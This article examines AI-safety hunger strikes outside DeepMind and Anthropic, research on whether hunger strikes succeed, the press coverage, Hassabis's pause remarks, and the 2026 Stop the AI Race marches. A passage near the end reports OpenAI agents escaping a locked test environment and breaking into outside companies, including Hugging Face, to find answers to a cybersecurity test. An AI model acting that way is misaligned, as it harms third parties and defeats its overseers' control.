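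When Remmelt reposted Trazzi's announcement, he said hunger strikes might become a trend and urged anyone considering one to take vitamins and electrolytes. Trazzi had hoped that others would join. Each new striker could seem a success to supporters but another casualty to the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum. The livestream also suggests that imitators may not copy a protest's planning or its demand.

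Another forum member thought the community was too quick to call hunger strikes useless. The member had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that such protests work, but very unsure whether the finding applied to hunger strikes. Seven people voted to agree with the comment and none to disagree, which made the member suspect that critics had been more likely to speak up.

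The same figure appears in *Do protests work*, a review on the forum that considers only the highest-quality research on protest outcomes. The review also limits the 90% to certain contexts and warns that the results may not hold elsewhere. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth was more cautious in an interview published by the Belfer Center, saying there was no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own, and that they have much more potential when people combine them with strikes, boycotts and other methods. No boycott or walkout accompanied the hunger strike.

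### What research says about hunger strikes

On LessWrong, one defender of the strikes saw them as a useful step even if they failed, because a movement learns what works by trying things. A critic replied that people can learn what a hunger strike does by studying past ones, without attempting one themselves.

The broadest research on the question is *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008), which covers hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004. It draws cases from the New York Times, The Economist and the news digest Keesing's, and compares who went on hunger strike, where, when and why. Most strikes were small and brief, and they were "relatively successful" against the state. People tended to use the tactic when they had little power and few other political openings, and it often depended on mobilising third parties.

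The finding means a hunger strike can work without a crowd or a long fast, which is better news for the strikers than Samin's criticism suggests. But the sample probably makes success look more common than it is, because these publications would not have covered a strike that nobody noticed. The finding also concerns governments, whereas this strike targeted a company.

*Starving for Justice*, a 2013 article in The Nation, reports that most modern hunger strikers have been prisoners. A state controls the conditions its prisoners are protesting against, and the public will hold it responsible if they die in custody. Scanlan told the magazine that no target wants a martyr, and that a campaign typically wins concessions once it reaches that point. The article adds that a fasting body usually begins to break down after about forty days. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days and Trazzi after about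 a week, both before the stage at which, by Scanlan's account, targets tend to give in.

Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) is more pessimistic about hunger strikes in the United States, where most people have no personal or religious connection to fasting. In early Ireland, a person with a claim against someone of higher rank could fast on the debtor's doorstep, and the debtor was responsible if the person died, but an American chief executive feels no such obligation. According to the article, a hunger striker on an executive's doorstep will probably end up in jail or dead "with no win". The best results come from long, well-planned campaigns with people willing to fast to the death and a wide network behind them, the article argues.

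The cases in these two articles show how much the setting matters:

| Hunger strike | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irish republican prisoners, 1981 | Bobby Sands and others, ten of whom died | No concessions when it ended, but more IRA recruits and more sympathetic international coverage |
| Mitch Snyder, Washington, under President Reagan | A campaigner for homeless people who also used occupations and other tactics | The promise of a federal building for a shelter, then further fasts when the renovation money did not arrive |
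| Samer Issawi, Israel, 2012–13 | One Palestinian prisoner whose condition set off clashes | Agreement to release him eight months later |
| Kostas Sakkas, Greece, 2013 | One prisoner, with 6,000 supporters marching in Athens | Release on bail two days after a doctor said he was close to death |
| California prisons, 2013 | About 30,000 prisoners at the start | A promise of hearings from two state legislators |

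These outcomes depended on more than the number of strikers. Issawi and Sakkas each won more for themselves than 30,000 strikers in California did, because their governments feared what would follow a death. Snyder is the closest match to the AI strikers because he was also free and making demands of someone powerful. But he had an established campaign behind him, and his target was a president who could hand over a building.

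None of these cases involved a company. DeepMind did not hold Trazzi captive, and he had other ways to reach the public, including his own films. He also lacked a large organised following. The historical record therefore gives little reason to expect that two or three outsiders could force an AI company to change course. It is weaker evidence on whether they could achieve Trazzi's more modest aims, which were to win a public promise that required little of the company and to start an argument among employees.

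### The test for the end of the year

In his first answer to Samin, Trazzi said it was too early to judge strikes that had just begun, and that he would happily discuss the question again at the end of the year. Samin agreed, suggested that Trazzi post any predictions in advance, and said he would "somewhat" change his mind if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. Another reader scheduled an email for 20 December to remind them both.

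Samin and Trazzi had not agreed on what would count as success. Samin's test was whether the strike went viral in the United States, whose government he thought would have to act, but he did not say how large an audience that would take. Trazzi was confident that the London strike would do more good than harm, which could be true even if few Americans heard of it. He gave his answer on 8 January in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), releasing a 22-minute documentary about the protest and offering it to Samin as the promised look back.

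## Press coverage, Hassabis's answer and the marches of 2026

### How reporters covered the strike

Samin judged the strikes by whether coverage of them went viral in the United States and explained why scientists think AI might kill everyone. Some reporters explained this, while others wrote mainly about the men's fasting.

Business Insider gave Trazzi's argument the most space. In the essay based on its conversation with him, Trazzi explained step by step why he feared an AI that builds its own successors and why he was not asking DeepMind to stop alone. The news report was less clear, because its opening summary said only that he and Reichstadter were demanding that AI companies halt development. It quoted his conditional request near the end, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought he wanted a unilateral halt. The reporter also quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the danger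 to office jobs, which was not why Trazzi was protesting at Pancras Square.

The San Francisco Standard treated the strikes as a human-interest story. Its headline said the strikers wanted "an end to AI", although Reichstadter had no objection to limited systems and Trazzi was asking for a conditional pause. Its reporters described the video call between the strikers and Reichstadter's last dinner of chicken and pasta. They quoted the public statement on extinction risk and mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, shares the concern, but they did not explain how an AI system might escape human control.

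The Telegraph ran the headline "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google", but the passage Murrell quotes from the article is much kinder to the strikers. In it, Matthew Field pointed out that Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed the extinction statement while the industry put hundreds of billions of dollars into new models. Trazzi had complained of the same mismatch between words and actions. Murrell, however, wrote that experts doubt AI will wipe out humanity, and suggested that bias, job losses and mass surveillance might be better reasons to protest.

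Futurism, an American technology site, was sympathetic to the protest but sceptical of the danger that prompted it. In *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, Wilkins quoted Reichstadter's warnings at length, but wrote that scholars think AGI is probably decades away, if it ever comes, and that companies talk up a race towards it to keep investors interested and frighten regulators. He ended with Kim Crawley, the founder of another protest group, who was angry that AI companies want to stop paying people to think.

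The Verge, also American, obtained DeepMind's only public comment, the general statement that safety is a priority. The strikes therefore reached national outlets in the United States, where Samin had expected little coverage. Judging by the coverage, though, they did not pass his test, since there is no sign that any of these stories went viral there and the message varied a great deal between them.

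### The film of January 2026

In the post accompanying his documentary of 8 January, Trazzi said the film showed "the main impact we had". He cited coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. He added that much more had happened than he could fit into the film, and listed it in a thread on X.

Trazzi's plan included both press attention and private sympathy, so it was fair to count them as successes, though they were the easiest parts to achieve. He did not say that DeepMind had changed any policy or that Hassabis had replied. Less than two weeks later, Hassabis was asked almost the same question Trazzi had asked him in September.

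### Hassabis at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so."

New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the rest of his reply from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis said he had always dreamed that researchers would work together as AGI came close, perhaps in an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. But he said that even if the whole West paused, it would be "no use" unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

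In July, Hassabis returned to the subject in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable models before release. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". The table compares both statements with what Trazzi had asked for.

| | What Hassabis would do | Who else would have to take part | Form |
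|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's demand, September 2025 | Commit DeepMind to a halt | All the other major AI companies | A public statement |
| Davos, January 2026 | Advocate a pause | Companies and countries around the world | A reply to a hypothetical question |
| Essay, July 2026 | Support a body able to coordinate a slowdown | The leading labs, whatever their country | A signed essay |

The difference between advocating a pause and committing to one matters most for Trazzi's plan. A chief executive can advocate a pause while still training models, but once he commits to one, he must stop when the condition is met or visibly break his word. Hassabis's answer, "I think so", gives rivals little extra confidence that DeepMind would stop.

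Including countries also makes the condition much harder to meet. Under Hassabis's wording, DeepMind could carry on until governments had agreed too, and he admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Because he was answering an interviewer, he also made no commitment that anyone could later hold the company to.

Wright reported that AI safety advocates cheered the answer online, but thought it "a pretty easy thing to say" when nobody expected all the others to agree. Samin's objection to the demand itself was similar. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Hassabis and Amodei both told an audience at Davos they would prefer a slower pace, and that Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

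Hassabis's answer is less surprising given his earlier remarks. In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium because only the signatories would have stopped, the whole world including China would need to join, and nobody would have been monitoring it. Chang's question removed most of these objections by supposing that everyone was willing. But he had also argued that a long moratorium could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving and many more people would have enough computing power to join the race when it ended. A worldwide pause on models alone would not solve that, so at Davos he was somewhat warmer towards a pause than before.

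Trazzi's new campaign, Stop the AI Race, soon claimed the answer as progress. In an early version of its invitation to a march in San Francisco, the campaign wrote that "Demis has taken the first step" (Stop The AI Race, 2026). In the final version, it noted that a conditional pause had been the main request of the September protest. Hassabis's answer was similar to that request and came after it, so the protest could have influenced him. But neither Wright's account nor Transformer's mentions the strike, and Hassabis presented his answer as a position he had long held publicly. Chang may have known about the protest when she chose her question, but there is no evidence that she did.

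The causes of the July essay are better documented. Interviewed in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described the cyberattacks that AI had made possible as "warning shots". He also called the US government's overnight freeze of Anthropic's most powerful models, with no established procedure for releasing them, "a bit of a wake-up call". He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and hoped to have the new body running by the end of the year.

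Most of the plan in Hassabis's essay concerns testing. Labs would share models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and would later have to pass the tests to sell in the American market. Semafor summarised the essay as a call for government oversight and potentially a mandated pause, which makes the slowdown sound more central than it was. Hassabis did write of slowing development, not only releases, but he did not say that DeepMind would stop if its rivals did.

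### Stop the AI Race

The first march took place on 21 March 2026. In its final invitation, Stop The AI Race (2026) addressed the hunger strike's conditional demand to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The early version had also mentioned independent auditors to check that labs complied.

The organisers tried to show that the companies had already moved some way towards what the marchers wanted. They cited Amodei's remark at Davos that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race, and a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a lab that was closer to AGI. They also complained that in February Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its commitment to pause if its own AI became too dangerous.

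That commitment was different because it depended on how dangerous Anthropic's models were, not on what its rivals did. Its withdrawal supported the campaign's view that a company cannot be relied on to stop alone while others race ahead. It is also a reason to doubt the campaign's remedy, because if Anthropic could withdraw one voluntary promise, it could withdraw a conditional one, perhaps just when the condition was about to be met.

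Reports of the turnout differed. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began. Futurism reported nearly 200, and the invitation page lists 189 people as having gone. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. It was much larger than the three-person hunger strike, but still small by the standards of most political movements.

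Reichstadter marched too, although he had wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Campbell correctly reported the demand as a conditional pause and quoted Trazzi saying that once everyone had agreed to it, "I think we can enforce this". Six months after the hunger strike, some coverage still omitted the condition, with Futurism reporting that the marchers wanted a complete stop to AI development.

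The campaign planned its second march for 27 June but held it on 11 July. Stop The AI Race (2026) put Hassabis back on its list of chief executives addressed, so the organisers evidently did not consider his Davos answer the commitment they wanted. They also widened the condition to include China, which brought it closer to what he had said at Davos. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of people gathered at OpenAI before marching to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates of attendance ranged from about 200 to 400.

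The organisers had expected 13 groups, some of them more concerned about data centres than about extinction. The conditional demand also attracted people who might have avoided a general protest against AI. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad, but was impressed by a protest movement with a definite objective that someone could meet. He was not sure the danger was as great as the most pessimistic marchers believed, but he wanted people to have time to make sense of the models they already had.

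Sloan also pointed to a statement by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company the marchers were walking towards. The institute said that if there were systems for checking that other developers had really slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as well. This was probably the lab statement closest to Trazzi's demand, and it addressed the risk that other developers would only pretend to slow down. But the checking systems did not yet exist, and Trazzi objected that expecting to pause is not the same as committing to it.

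### The labs ask for help

By then, people inside the labs had their own reasons to want slower AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause.

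On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Protesters had not brought about a pause at any company.

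A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, the same fear Trazzi had described outside DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted only the option of a pause.

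According to an early count that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Amodei signed, and so did Anca Dragan, DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Hassabis was not among the prominent signatories thezvi listed.

Critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* asked why China would wait, and suspected the big labs of trying to protect their position. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the companies "could just stop". The letter cited competitive pressure as the reason they didn't, but a conditional promise to stop could have addressed that pressure. Amodei could have made such a promise without waiting for Washington, though signing the letter did not commit him to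 doing so.

The calls became more urgent in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on the 4th, state lawmakers urged the labs to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development. Trazzi had hoped that public promises would lead to this kind of coordination. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Amodei and Altman called for government help in slowing the pace.

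US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, questioned the companies' sincerity, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

None of these accounts mentions the hunger strike as a cause. The breach and the progress of automated research explain the timing much better, and the lab employees who spoke out had seen both firsthand.

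### Asking San Francisco to act

Stop the AI Race answered the September statements with a rally on 17 September. Because Washington had not responded to Amodei and Altman, the campaign asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters near the software conference, far fewer than in July. The organisers had called the rally at short notice, for a Thursday morning.

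The new request dropped the most useful feature of the old one, Trazzi's condition meant to avoid putting companies that paused at a disadvantage. A pause in San Francisco would have stopped work at OpenAI's and Anthropic's headquarters, while DeepMind's researchers in London and every Chinese lab could have carried on. The two companies could also have escaped the pause by moving the work elsewhere.

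On 20 October the campaign joined a protest led by Irreplaceable, a group whose founders include climate activists and union leaders. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes it as a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke to about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. The protesters wanted a pause so that Congress and the public could set rules for AI, and some carried signs about data centres' water use.
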